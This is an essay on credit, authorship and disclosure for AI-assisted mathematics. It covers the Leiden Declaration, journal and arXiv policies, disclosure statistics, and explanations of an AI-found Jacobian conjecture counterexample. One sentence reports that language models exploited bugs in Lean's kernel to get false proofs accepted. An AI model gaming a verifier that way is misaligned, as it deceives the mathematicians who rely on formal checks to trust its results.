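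A physics preprint from February 2026 presents a formula that GPT-5.2 proposed. The formula describes interactions that physicists had assumed for decades could not happen between gluons, the particles that bind quarks together. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, researchers from Harvard and Cambridge verified it. Kevin Weil, the OpenAI vice president who had announced the ten Erdős "solutions" four months before, signed the paper alongside physicists, "on behalf of" OpenAI. His signature gives readers someone to hold accountable for GPT-5.2's contribution. But bibliographies omit the words "on behalf of", so later citations will list Weil as if he had helped derive the formula.

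### A machine cannot answer for errors

The Leiden Declaration (2026), which appeared two weeks after the unit distance proof, reserves credit and responsibility for people. The main argument for such a rule is that authors have to answer for their work and a machine can't. Most publishers exclude AI authors for this reason.

Gowers attended the workshop that led to the declaration but did not sign it, as he explains in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*. His main objection to the rule on authorship, which Harris quotes, is that if an AI read the literature, picked its own problems, solved them and formalized the solutions, so that nobody seriously doubted them, there would be "nothing for a human to take credit for or responsibility for". Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture, told Harris he had the same objection. Both gave the unit distance result as an example of a theorem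 whose rightful author is an AI.

Part of what Gowers imagines has already happened to this theorem. *Beyond the Library* (2026) uses AI agents to formalize OpenAI's paper in 14,831 lines of Lean. The formal proof assumes two results from the earlier literature, both compared by hand with the original sources. Readers still need assurance about those two results and the wording of the theorem, but no longer about the rest of the proof.

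But authors are responsible for more than correctness. Wood complained that OpenAI's paper did not properly cite a history of closely related ideas, and Lean cannot detect that kind of omission. Someone has to add the references, apologize to the people left out, and decide what the paper should claim. So Gowers is wrong that nothing would be left to take responsibility for if every proof came with a formal version.

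This supports having at least one responsible person on every paper, but it doesn't follow that every author must be a person. A reader of Harris's *Quick clarification on authorship* suggested that an AI could be a co-author as long as the human authors took responsibility for everything in the paper, including the AI's part. Human co-authors often do roughly this already. The number theorist on a joint paper may be unable to defend the geometry, but she has agreed to take responsibility for it. Another reader, replying to OpenAI's statement, said that credit for a work's good points should go to whoever takes the blame for its bad ones, which would rule out an AI co-author. That principle has worked well for people because it discourages them from signing carelessly. A model does not respond to blame in this way, so tying credit to blame wouldn't make it more careful.

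### A machine needs no career

Mathematicians get jobs by getting credit for theorems, and a model doesn't need a job. On this argument, leaving out a model's name does no harm, whereas a young mathematician needs to be named.

The argument is a sound reason not to worry about the model's interests, but it does not justify naming a person as author in the model's place. If Chen, Sellke and Sawhney had signed the paper alone, a hiring committee could have credited them with one of the best results of the decade in discrete geometry and ranked them above candidates who had proved their own theorems. The rule would then harm those candidates, whom it was meant to protect.

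Qi Guo, of Renmin University, would separate the author line from the assessment of merit. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) would subtract from a paper everything that standard AI tools can reproduce and credit only what remains, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating a concept or taking responsibility for the mathematics. Someone who had only passed on a prompt would get very little credit, even as sole author. But Guo would also subtract work that a person did by hand if a machine could have done it. Because models improve every month, a mathematician could start a proof that merits credit and find that it merits none by the time she finishes, even though she did what her profession used to reward.

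In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose that departments base hiring less on papers and more on talks, discussion, oral examination and mentoring. Hiring committees would then have less reason to care who is named as a paper's author. Judging candidates this way takes committees more time than counting publications, but it would reward the mathematician in Guo's scheme for what she had learned from her proof.

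### Author lines that mislead

The strongest case against human-only authorship is that readers use an author line to find out who had the ideas, and the line will mislead them if an AI had the ideas but can't be named. Fortnow imagines a professor who writes a paper by email with a student, with both contributing equally. The professor then discovers that the student was mostly passing the emails to ChatGPT and sending back its replies. Fortnow would take the student's name off, but he admits that it would feel strange to publish the paper as the professor's work alone, which is what human-only authorship requires.

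Defenders can answer that the professor should disclose what ChatGPT did, so that anyone who reads the paper will know. But most people learn of a theorem through a citation, a talk or a textbook, and those usually give only the authors' names. To solve the problem, the disclosure would need to be included with the citation.

Author lines on papers by people are not always accurate either. In *Odd Scenarios about Research Claims and Authorships* (2026), Gasarch describes two professors who prove a theorem but leave their names off the paper to help the career of the graduate student who wrote it up. Mathematicians put up with this because it is rare and generous. A rule that routinely produced misleading author lines would be more serious, especially as the number of AI proofs is growing fast.

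Geordie Williamson, of the University of Sydney, signed the Leiden Declaration but disagreed with allowing only human authors. In his comment on the declaration's *Signatories* page, he calls this "already (!) unrealistic". He gives no reasons there, but the unit distance paper supports his view, because any human author OpenAI could have named would have been somebody who ran the model, checked its answer or helped to build it.

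Harris accepts that people can reasonably hold Gowers's position, but denies that reason alone can settle the matter. He argues that authorship is a social convention, and a fairly recent one, so deciding who may be an author is a political choice, meaning one that expresses a community's values. He favours human-only authorship and would call something an author only if it intends to be one. If a pile of blocks fell over and happened to spell out a proof, nobody would call the blocks the author. He also points out that no one proposed convicting the tank after the gas leak at Bhopal in India, though the courts spent decades deciding who was responsible.

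Harris is right that no fact about a proof determines whose name goes on it. But a political choice has consequences that people can investigate. A survey could find out, for example, whether readers misunderstand where a result came from. Harris's examples are also less apt than they seem. The blocks fell by accident, while the model's working notes show it trying one construction after another and then, according to Shankar, pursuing the crucial idea methodically. The tank example supports holding the owner responsible, and OpenAI has accepted responsibility. But the example has no bearing on credit, because the tank hadn't discovered anything.

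András Juhász, of the University of Oxford, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the aim of mathematics is to enlarge public knowledge, and that anyone who wants to keep AI away from certain problems should explain how the public would benefit. He thinks people can still value a human proof as a human achievement, as they value handcrafted goods, and expects human and AI-assisted work to coexist. If he is right, mathematicians who want credit for their own proofs have a particular interest in accurate author lines, because readers will value a proof as human work only if they can trust that the named author produced it.

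## The Leiden Declaration and the rules of journals and arXiv

OpenAI published the unit distance proof itself, so no journal editor had to approve its list of authors. Most mathematicians need a journal to accept their papers, and many journals have had rules on AI since 2023. On June 2, 2026, a group of researchers issued the Leiden Declaration, which is not binding and has more than 2,600 signatories. Journals and signatories largely agree that authors should disclose their use of AI. It is less clear how many authors do so and whether disclosure harms their careers.

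### How mathematicians wrote the declaration

Ursula Martin, Michael Harris and Rodrigo Ochigame had the idea in a pub during a conference in Cambridge. They decided to hold a workshop at the next meeting all three would attend, as Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology recalls in Cursor's *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration*. That meeting was in Leiden in September 2025. About 60 people from ten countries came, including philosophers, historians and social scientists as well as mathematicians. Sixteen of them spent the next eight months writing the declaration, among them Harris, who defended human-only authorship against Gowers.

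Portegies, who led the drafting, looked for points on which the members' views overlapped. The work was slow, and Ochigame, an anthropologist, says in Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* that he may never have seen so much debate over such a short text. The 11-page declaration does not forbid any particular use of AI in research, probably because Portegies looked for common ground, so mathematicians who avoid language models can sign it, as can those who use them every day.

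Portegies counted more than 1,500 signatures on the Leiden Declaration in the first days. *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) gives more than 2,100 by June 11, and the declaration's website later listed 2,616. Terence Tao and Peter Scholze endorsed it, as did the International Mathematical Union (IMU), which represents mathematicians from all countries. According to Silicon Reckoner, others besides Gowers also declined to sign because of the rule on authorship.

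### Five values and five threats

The Leiden Declaration starts from five values that its drafters consider characteristic of mathematics, and sets a threat from AI against each:

| Value | Threat |
|---|---|
| Proofs give the highest degree of certainty and explain why theorems are true | AI produces plausible arguments that may be wrong, and formal statements that may not mean what readers think, and referees struggle to keep up |
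| Every result has particular authors, who take credit and responsibility for it | Models reuse published work without citing it, and developers often train them on texts without proper permission |
| Anyone with enough skill can check an argument, without secret knowledge or private equipment | Universities and funders may reward AI use for its own sake, which harms people who lack access to the tools or refuse to use them |
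| Mathematicians judge work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance | Companies announce results in press releases before outsiders can evaluate them, and exaggerate the machine's part |
| Mathematicians develop understanding and judgement, and choose their own questions | Companies draw research towards questions that suit AI |

These values are partly ideals. The proof of the four colour theorem gives great certainty but explains very little, and mathematicians accepted the classification of finite simple groups for two decades before anyone could have checked all of it. The drafters allow for such cases by saying that an argument may be extremely long or difficult, as long as understanding it requires nothing private.

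The third pair in the table is the weakest match, because the value concerns checking and the threat mostly concerns careers. Portegies gives Scientific American a more direct example of secrecy. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three difficult competition problems, but more than a year passed before a journal published the methods. Even here, the value as the drafters wrote it applies only to arguments. A company can publish a full proof and keep the system that found it private, as OpenAI did with the unit distance proof. Later disclosure proposals differ on whether authors should also reveal how they found a proof.

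### What the declaration asks of authors

The Leiden Declaration has 11 recommendations for individual mathematicians, eight for societies and funders, and four for governments, followed by an appeal to AI companies. It recommends that authors add a section called "Tool and computational resource disclosure" to each paper. The section should cover proof assistants and other mathematical software as well as language models, so Appel and Haken's 1976 computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem would have needed one. The declaration also recommends that referees who use AI say how they used it.

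Responsibility for a paper, including for complete and accurate citations, stays "exclusively with the human authors". An author who published one of the solutions to Schwartz's problem could not blame the model for leaving out Schwartz's name. Credit also belongs only to people. The drafters' reason is that AI can obscure the collective human labour behind a result but does not replace it, whereas the usual reason is accountability.

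The Leiden Declaration asks authors to search beyond the sources they already know for the earlier work that made a result possible, because AI models often fail to identify the sources they draw on. If authors cannot establish where an idea came from, they should say so in the paper. In the First Proof solutions that resembled Dan Turetsky's arguments, such a statement would at least have led readers to his papers.

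The declaration comes closest to requiring understanding in a cautious recommendation to societies. Their policies "might include" human descriptions of the central arguments in AI proofs, formal verification where appropriate, or review by outsiders before submission. Someone who can describe a proof's central argument understands its plan, though perhaps not every step. Requiring such a description is a weaker condition than Tao's expert talk, but it would still exclude many AI proofs on the Erdős problems website. The declaration offers no way to publish a correct proof that nobody can describe.

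### Rules that journals can enforce

A journal can refuse a paper that breaks its rules or retract it later. In February 2023, the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals and publishers, said that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work, and that authors who use such a tool should say which one and how. *Nature* had announced much the same rules a month earlier. On authorship and disclosure, the declaration repeated what many scientific journals already required. It went further with the duty to search for uncited sources and the idea of human descriptions.

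The American Mathematical Society, the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics (SIAM) and the IMU's Committee on Publishing have also issued material on the subject. The declaration's drafters want such bodies to lead in setting policy. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the IMU committee, told Scientific American that AI can be extremely helpful but that this benefit looks small next to the "huge mess around it". Journal editors are receiving more AI proofs than they can vet. Agricola welcomed the declaration as a starting point for decisions.

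Some publishers are moving from recommending AI statements to requiring them. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, writes that Springer has told the editors of a journal he serves that it will require one with every new submission by the end of 2026. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants all journals and conferences to require detailed statements, and wants authors to treat them as part of the research rather than a chore. He opens his own essay with one, reporting that he used a GPT-5.6 model to find examples and legal precedents, to find words he could define but not recall, and to help with the bibliography, and that he wrote all the text himself. Readers therefore know which parts of the essay to check for machine errors.

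But a rule alone may change very little. Researchers at Peking University examined 75,000 scientific papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 disclosed the use of AI writing tools, although 70% of journals had clear rules on it. According to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026), about one in 40 of the papers the researchers suspected of using AI disclosed it. The Scientist reports that the share of suspected papers was similar in journals with and without AI policies.

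These figures cover all of science, and they depend on software that estimates how likely it is that a machine wrote a text. The software can't reliably distinguish a paper that an AI wrote from one whose English an AI corrected. It would also miss the AI's contribution if a mathematician took a proof from a model and wrote it up in her own words, which is the case that matters most for credit. Still, 76 is so small that better software would hardly change the conclusion that most authors ignored the rules.

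### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

Mathematicians usually post a paper on arXiv before a journal has accepted it, and the date of posting helps to establish priority. Volunteer moderators look through the papers, but arXiv does not referee them. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

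On October 1, 2026, arXiv began to limit each person to two submissions a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that a practical limit used to exist on how fast anyone could write papers, so moderators only had to restrain the few people who far exceeded it. AI has removed that limit. She calls the new rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

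Submissions rose despite the limit, reaching 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). They grew 4% in a month, compared with an average of about 3% a month over the previous two years. Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the limit, so one month is not enough to call it a failure.

One weakness is that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting. A group of five could still submit ten papers a month, while someone working alone could submit only two.

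Avasthi (2026) objects in principle to arXiv's limit on submissions. She points out that rejected papers count towards the limit and that nobody may have more than three submissions under consideration at once. In her view, arXiv has tied the pace of science to the time its volunteers can spare. She argues that work people finish quickly with AI is still human science, because people still choose the questions and judge the results. She is right that a limit on numbers doesn't select the best papers. But referees and readers also have limited time. If arXiv let everything through, they would be overloaded too, and a result that no one has time to read adds little to what mathematicians understand.

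The limit does have one advantage over rules that apply only to AI-assisted work. It applies equally to all submitters, so nobody can escape it by hiding their use of AI.

### How many mathematicians disclose AI use

Mathematicians seem to disclose AI use much more often than the scientists in the Peking study. Abrishami's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share of arXiv mathematics papers acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Six per cent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

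In the week of September 14, Hendrik De Bie, a professor at Ghent University, opened every new arXiv paper in classical analysis and representation theory. Of the 152 papers, 53 disclosed using AI for the mathematics and eight disclosed using it only for such things as language, typesetting or figures, so 40% disclosed some use of AI. Six stated that the authors had used no AI, and 85 had no statement. In late November, Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI.

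The three counts cover different papers and use different definitions, so they do not form a single series, but they clearly show disclosure rising. The rise since April could come entirely from wider use of AI rather than greater honesty, because the share of papers that disclose AI use depends on both how many used it and how many of those disclose it. De Bie would have found the same figure if 40% of papers had used AI and all had disclosed it, or if 80% had used it and half had disclosed it.

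De Bie also wrote to all the papers' authors, about 300 people, and asked those without a statement to add one. He had received 33 replies by the time he reported the results. Several authors promised to include a statement when they revised their papers, so at least some of the omissions came from habit rather than a wish to conceal anything. Others disclosed that they had used AI but refused to name the model.

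### What a disclosure should contain

De Bie asks for a statement like the methods section of a scientific paper. It should name the model, list the theorems or lemmas the model contributed to, and specify whether it was used for exploration, proof or review. Authors should also disclose money from AI companies or early access to their models. Guo prefers a statement of what the tools did and would normally leave out product names, which he regards as advertising. His concern is understandable when companies use theorems to promote their models. But naming the model helps readers repeat the work and judge how far to trust an unchecked remark, and these benefits seem to outweigh the free publicity.

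In *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, Boldt (2026) makes heavier demands. He wants anyone who reports a result found by a language model to publish three things:

- an explanation by a person, which corrects the model's habit of rushing the new steps, places the result in its field and suggests where to go next;
- a formal proof, though not necessarily one tidy enough to join mathlib;
- the exact version of the model, every prompt, and any harness that guided it.

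Boldt argues that prompts should be published because prompting could otherwise become a secret art. He compares this to the sixteenth century, when mathematicians hid their solution to the cubic equation. His example of good practice is OpenAI's July 2026 proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem about networks. The company released the whole two-page prompt it used to have several agents try different approaches and others look for flaws in their work. Another mathematician could adapt that method to a different problem, although OpenAI did not say which version of the model it had used. Boldt lists the unit distance proof among the results without a published prompt, but OpenAI's paper includes one.

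Publishing a prompt does not make a result fully reproducible, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Boldt replies that people can run the prompt several times and compare the answers, much as chemists describe their apparatus in detail while knowing that chance still plays a part. Readers can check a finished proof without rerunning the model. The prompt matters more for judging how much a person contributed, since a prompt that contains the decisive idea changes who deserves credit for it.

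The demand for a formal proof has a different purpose, which is to protect readers from errors. Boldt admits that the protection is imperfect, partly because language models have found bugs in Lean's kernel and used them to get false proofs accepted. Independent checkers therefore remain useful, and so does a person who can tell whether the argument makes sense.

A short rating is easier to compare across papers than a page of description. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind propose standard levels for how autonomously an AI worked and how new the result is, together with "human-AI interaction cards" to make the collaboration visible. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, divide the work more finely. They study information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression, and they propose separate levels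 for four stages, with checking split into reasoning and computation:

| Stage | Levels |
|---|---|
| Formulating the problem | F-0: people posed it. F-1: AI changed it in an important way. F-2: AI proposed it |
| Finding a solution | S-0: short prompts. S-1: a long exchange between people and AI. S-2: a program that runs the AI through repeated attempts, tools or several agents |
| Checking the reasoning | A-0: nobody has checked all of it. A-1: the authors or their collaborators have. A-2: an independent expert has. A-3: a proof assistant has |
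| Checking the computation | N-0: the proof does not depend on any. N-1: ordinary numerical evidence. N-2: a rigorous certificate. N-3: someone has repeated the check independently or tied it formally to the theorem |
| Writing the paper | T-0: AI led. T-1: the authors revised an AI text. T-2: people led |

A theorem is only as secure as the weakest check it depends on. If a proof reduces a theorem to a calculation, even a perfect certificate for the calculation does little to establish the theorem until somebody has checked the reduction. For the four colour theorem, Frank Allaire's independent rerun would put the computation at N-3, and Jean Mayer's refereeing would put the discharging at A-2, yet the known mistake was in the discharging. A level records who checked a proof but not how thoroughly, so a sentence about what each checker covered is still necessary.

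Tian and Narayanan reject percentages, such as "60% human". A half-page lemma may overcome the only real obstacle, and a person's reduction may have allowed the model to find that lemma. They also distinguish between where an argument came from and who checked it. If a model supplies a lemma and the authors verify it, the lemma is better supported but still came from the model.

### A disclosure for one theorem

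The proof of a theorem about infinite-dimensional spaces gives these proposals a realistic trial. In a normed space, every vector has a length, and the distance between two vectors is the length of their difference. An older theorem by John Elton and Edward Odell states that every infinite-dimensional normed space contains an endless sequence of vectors of length 1 that are all at least 1 + ε apart, for some fixed ε above zero. In a complex space, one can also multiply a vector by a complex number θ of absolute value 1, which turns it without changing its length. Tomasz Kania asked whether the vectors can stay at least 1 + ε apart however one turns them:

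‖xₙ − θxₘ‖ ≥ 1 + ε for all n ≠ m and all θ with |θ| = 1.

This is easy in the most familiar space, where the squared length of a vector is the sum of the squared sizes of its entries. For the vectors (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …) and so on, the difference between the first and a turned copy of the second is (1, −θ, 0, …). Its length is √(1 + |θ|²) = √2, so ε can be 0.41. But if the length of a vector is the size of its largest entry, the same vectors are only 1 apart, so one needs better ones. Mathematicians already knew that every such space has a sequence whose distances are all greater than 1, but those distances might approach 1 along the sequence.

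Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026), in *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, prove that a fixed margin always exists. They record the history of the proof in unusual detail, so a short disclosure can draw on it:

> *Theorem 5.1.* Tomasz Kania proposed the problem, which was already in the literature. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found the proof without a mathematician supplying lemmas or choosing how to use its intermediate results. Its original output, which is on the project website, was essentially correct. The authors checked the proof and its references, edited the text and take responsibility for both. The model also found a second proof, which the authors have not fully checked. There is no formal proof. The levels are F-0, S-0 or S-2, A-1, N-0 and T-1.

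The statement takes under a hundred words and tells readers most of what they need to decide who did what. However, it doesn't give enough detail to determine the level for finding the solution. The Acuavivas describe direct interaction with ChatGPT and with agents that worked on a set of files, and say that partial results could inform later attempts. This could mean a few short prompts or an automated search. Publishing the prompts for this theorem alongside the output would show which it was, which supports Boldt on that point. The paper would not meet his demand for a formal proof.

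A single disclosure for the whole paper would mislead readers. The Acuavivas' fifth problem is about whether a certain space always survives intact in one of the pieces when it is split in two. The model's output had the right overall structure but was not a complete proof, so the authors had to reorganize it and work out arguments that the model had only indicated. They did much more of the work on this theorem than on Kania's, and only a disclosure for each theorem would make that clear.

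### When honesty costs credit

Acuaviva and Acuaviva also explain why an author might prefer not to disclose AI use. If people value a theorem less once they know that an AI helped to prove it, and cannot easily detect hidden AI use, then honest authors lose credit that they could have kept by hiding it. The temptation is greatest for young mathematicians, whose chances of a job may depend on two or three results.

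A little arithmetic shows how strong it can be. Suppose that a result counts as 1 if its author discloses no AI use and as d if she admits that AI helped. If she conceals it, she has a probability p of being found out, which costs her c in lost credit and reputation. Concealment then pays, on average, whenever

p × c < 1 − d.

If admitting AI use halves the credit for a result and one concealment in twenty comes to light, the penalty for exposure would have to exceed the full credit for ten such results to deter a mathematician from hiding it. A penalty that large could end the career of someone with only three results.

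The Acuavivas point to another, less visible harm. Mathematicians who expect to lose credit may keep AI away from their best ideas and use it only on questions they care less about. A good problem could then stay open for years because the person who understood it best was afraid a model would solve it.

Their remedy is to raise d to 1. Once authors have responsibly verified a theorem, its mathematical value should not depend on whether they found it with a pencil, a colleague or a language model. For a journal this is clearly right, because readers can use the theorem either way. A hiring committee, however, wants to know what the candidate will be able to do next. Someone who typed one prompt has shown less than someone who spent four years on paper strips, even if the theorems are equally good. The discount is therefore partly reasonable, because committees that ignored how a result came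 about would lose useful evidence.

But a committee can get that evidence without punishing honesty. Candidates gain less by hiding a model's role if the committee asks them to explain their theorems and answer questions, as Etingof and Gerovitch suggest. A detailed disclosure can also protect its author. A reader who sees only "the author used AI" may assume that the model did everything, whereas a statement that describes each stage of the work can show that the author posed the problem, found the gap in the model's first attempt and wrote the explanation. Tian and Narayanan expect such work to earn more credit as AI makes proofs easier to find.

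Guo's plan to subtract whatever AI can reproduce would weaken authors' reason to conceal their use of AI, although it sounds like the discount that the Acuavivas fear. He would subtract that work whether or not the author had used AI, so hiding the model would gain her nothing, at least for work that a standard tool can repeat.

Boldt's demands, by contrast, give authors a reason to hide their use of AI. He acknowledges that authors who use AI may find it unfair that they must provide formal proofs and prompts when other mathematicians do not. He replies that they have done substantially less work and should carry a heavier burden of proof, partly to protect referees from a flood of poor papers. This might be fair if everyone could see who had used AI, but in practice the burden would fall on those who admit it. An author with a weak, hastily generated paper would have the most to gain from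 keeping quiet. Requiring a careful explanation from every author, whether or not they used AI, would protect referees without this side effect.

De Bie advises authors to also state when they have used no AI. His sample includes 85 papers with no statement about AI use, and readers can't tell whether each author used none, forgot to mention it, or hid it. If a journal requires a statement from everyone, an author who wants to hide a model's work has to sign a false statement, which an editor who finds out can treat as misconduct. This raises c in the arithmetic above. The requirement may also deter people who would leave out their use of AI but would not lie about it. Springer's planned requirement would have these effects only if it also covers authors who used no AI.

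The rising number of disclosures suggests that many mathematicians already think honesty is worth losing some credit, or do not expect to lose any. The published counts do not separate young mathematicians in insecure jobs from professors with permanent posts, so we cannot tell whether both groups are equally willing to disclose. The loss of credit may also shrink as disclosure becomes more common. When 4% of papers disclosed AI use, a committee could treat them as exceptions, but it can hardly treat half the papers in the field that way.

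## The Jacobian conjecture: credit for explaining a result

A disclosure can record who found a proof and who checked it, but the people who later work out why the result is true are often not on the paper. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, who would prove the Riemann hypothesis with Claude four months later, posted a counterexample found by Anthropic's AI to the Jacobian conjecture. Readers could check it in minutes, but the post didn't explain why it worked. Other mathematicians did much of the mathematics over the next few weeks by working out an explanation.

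### Undoing a polynomial map

A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, one map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Subtracting the square of the second number from the first undoes this, and that is also a polynomial map. But squaring a single number can't be undone, because 3 and −3 both give 9.

The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches small regions around a point. It is the determinant of the matrix of the map's partial derivatives. For (x + y², y), the matrix has rows (1, 2y) and (0, 1), so the determinant is 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1 everywhere. For squaring, it is 2x, which is 0 at x = 0, where the negative numbers fold onto the positive ones. A map has an inverse near any point where its Jacobian determinant is not 0.

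The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, claims that a polynomial map of the complex numbers has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. A complex polynomial that is never 0 must be constant, so the conjecture amounts to saying that a polynomial map with an inverse near every point has an inverse overall. With one variable this is obvious, since a constant derivative gives a straight line. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, reports that mathematicians had also proved the conjecture for all maps of degree at most 2 and for maps of two variables of degree at most 100.

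### The map and the check

Alpöge announced the counterexample on X on July 19, during the football World Cup final. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from his post. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, he had used the model Claude Fable 5. The map sends (x, y, z) to three new numbers:

```
f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
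f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

To check it, a reader first computes the determinant, which has nine partial derivatives. At the points (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0) they are:

```
0  0  1          0  0  1
0  1  0          0  1  3
2  0  0          2 −3 −1
```

The first row of each matrix is 0, 0, 1, so its determinant equals that of the two-by-two block at the lower left. This is 0 × 0 − 1 × 2 = −2 for one point and 0 × (−3) − 1 × 2 = −2 for the other. At a general point the entries are long polynomials, but when we expand the determinant, every term containing x, y or z cancels and −2 remains.

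The reader then needs two points with the same image. The point (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0). For (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so

```
f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16      = −1/4
f₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2     = 0
```

The map also sends (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). An inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to three different points, so the map has no inverse and the conjecture is false.

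*Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that others had verified the result by the time Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning. That same day, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked it in the proof assistant Isabelle (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

The check gives no hint of how anyone could have found the map. Terence Tao made this point two days after the announcement in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The determinant of a map of degree seven can have degree 18, and such a polynomial has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant one. All of them have to vanish, although three polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust. (Tao's post has 1,299 and compares it with the 120 coefficients of a single polynomial, but his point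 is the same.)

### Three ways to split a cubic

Tao's explanation starts with the product of a linear polynomial as + bt and a quadratic cs² + dst + et², which is a cubic. A typical cubic has three different linear factors, any of which could be the original linear polynomial. Three pairs therefore give the same cubic, even if we count pairs that differ only by scale as the same.

Now suppose that the linear polynomial and the quadratic have no root in common. If the cubic changes very slightly, so do its roots, and we can still tell which root belongs to the linear polynomial. Multiplication therefore has an inverse near each such pair but no inverse overall. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture must have both properties.

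Each pair has five coefficients and each cubic has four, but the counterexample has three variables on each side. Doubling the linear polynomial and halving the quadratic leaves their product unchanged, so Tao fixes the scale by requiring a²e − abd + b²c = 1. This expression is 0 exactly when the two polynomials share a root, so the condition also ensures that they don't share one. He then keeps only the cubics in which the coefficient of s²t, ad + bc, is 1. That leaves three free coefficients in the cubic, and the two conditions together restrict the pairs to a three-dimensional surface in a five-dimensional space.

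The conjecture concerns ordinary three-dimensional space, so Tao still has to show that polynomial formulas turn this surface into that space. If a is not 0, we can choose b and c freely, and the two equations give d and e. If a is 0, the equations become b²c = 1 and bc = 1, so b and c are both 1 and we can choose d and e freely. Each value of a therefore gives a plane of solutions. Tao finds polynomial coordinates that join the planes smoothly, and after renaming the variables he arrives at exactly the map that Alpöge posted.

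The three points in the check are the three ways to split the cubic s²t − t³/4:

| Point | Linear polynomial | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | t | s² − t²/4 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | s − t/2 | t(s + t/2) |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −(s + t/2) | −t(s − t/2) |

Tao admitted that he had no fully satisfactory geometric reason why the planes fit together for this choice of cubics. In August, *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) gave a general criterion that identifies the choices that work, without any calculation in coordinates.

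### Tangent lines that escape to infinity

David Speyer published a different explanation on July 23, and Gao develops it. Two tangent lines to a parabola pass through any point outside it. If we describe a point by naming a tangent line and a position along it, the point has two descriptions. Speyer used a curve with three tangents through a typical point, so the map from descriptions to points is three-to-one. The determinant of that map is 0 only on the curve itself, where two of the tangents merge. A third variable lets us cancel the factor that causes the zero.

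Using Gao's notation, let u = 1 + xy, γ = 2 − 3xy − x²z and w = γu. Here w labels a tangent line and γ measures the position along it, starting from where the line touches the curve. Alpöge's map is then four simpler maps, one after another, whose determinants multiply:

| Step | Determinant |
|---|---|
| (x, y, z) → (x, u, γ) | −x³ |
| (x, u, γ) → (x, w, γ) | γ |
| (x, w, γ) → (C, P, Q), where C = γx, P = −3w² + 4w + 2γ and Q = −w³ + w² + γw | −2γ² |
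| (C, P, Q) → (Q/C², P/C, C) | −1/(γx)³ |

The product is −2, because every x and γ cancels. The last step divides by γx, which can be 0, but for this curve the divisions are exact and leave polynomials. A polynomial that equals −2 wherever γx is not 0 must equal −2 everywhere.

This calculation proves the same fact as multiplying out nine derivatives, but it also lets a reader see why the conjecture fails. In an ordinary three-to-one map, two of the three points eventually meet, and the determinant is 0 where they do. Here the division sends those two points to infinity before they meet, which the conjecture's condition on the determinant does not rule out.

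Readers can also vary the construction. On July 20, A. Gallagher (not Isabelle Gallagher, who called AI doping) had already built a family of counterexamples that includes, for any number from three upwards, a map sending that many points to each typical image point. In Speyer's picture, these come from curves with more tangents. Gao extended the picture from curves to higher-dimensional surfaces and found new counterexamples in four and five variables. The two-variable case remains open.

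### Why explaining has paid so badly

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) divides the people who contribute to human understanding of an AI-assisted proof into those who build the tools, those who solve problems with them, and those who understand the solution and help others understand it. For the Jacobian counterexample, Anthropic built the tool. According to Ramos and colleagues, Alpöge's announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the map. The explainers include Tao, Speyer and several others. Gao's abstract credits Alpöge with the refutation, Gallagher with the family and Speyer with the explanation, with a date for each, but does not mention Mathew, or Claude's part in the discovery.

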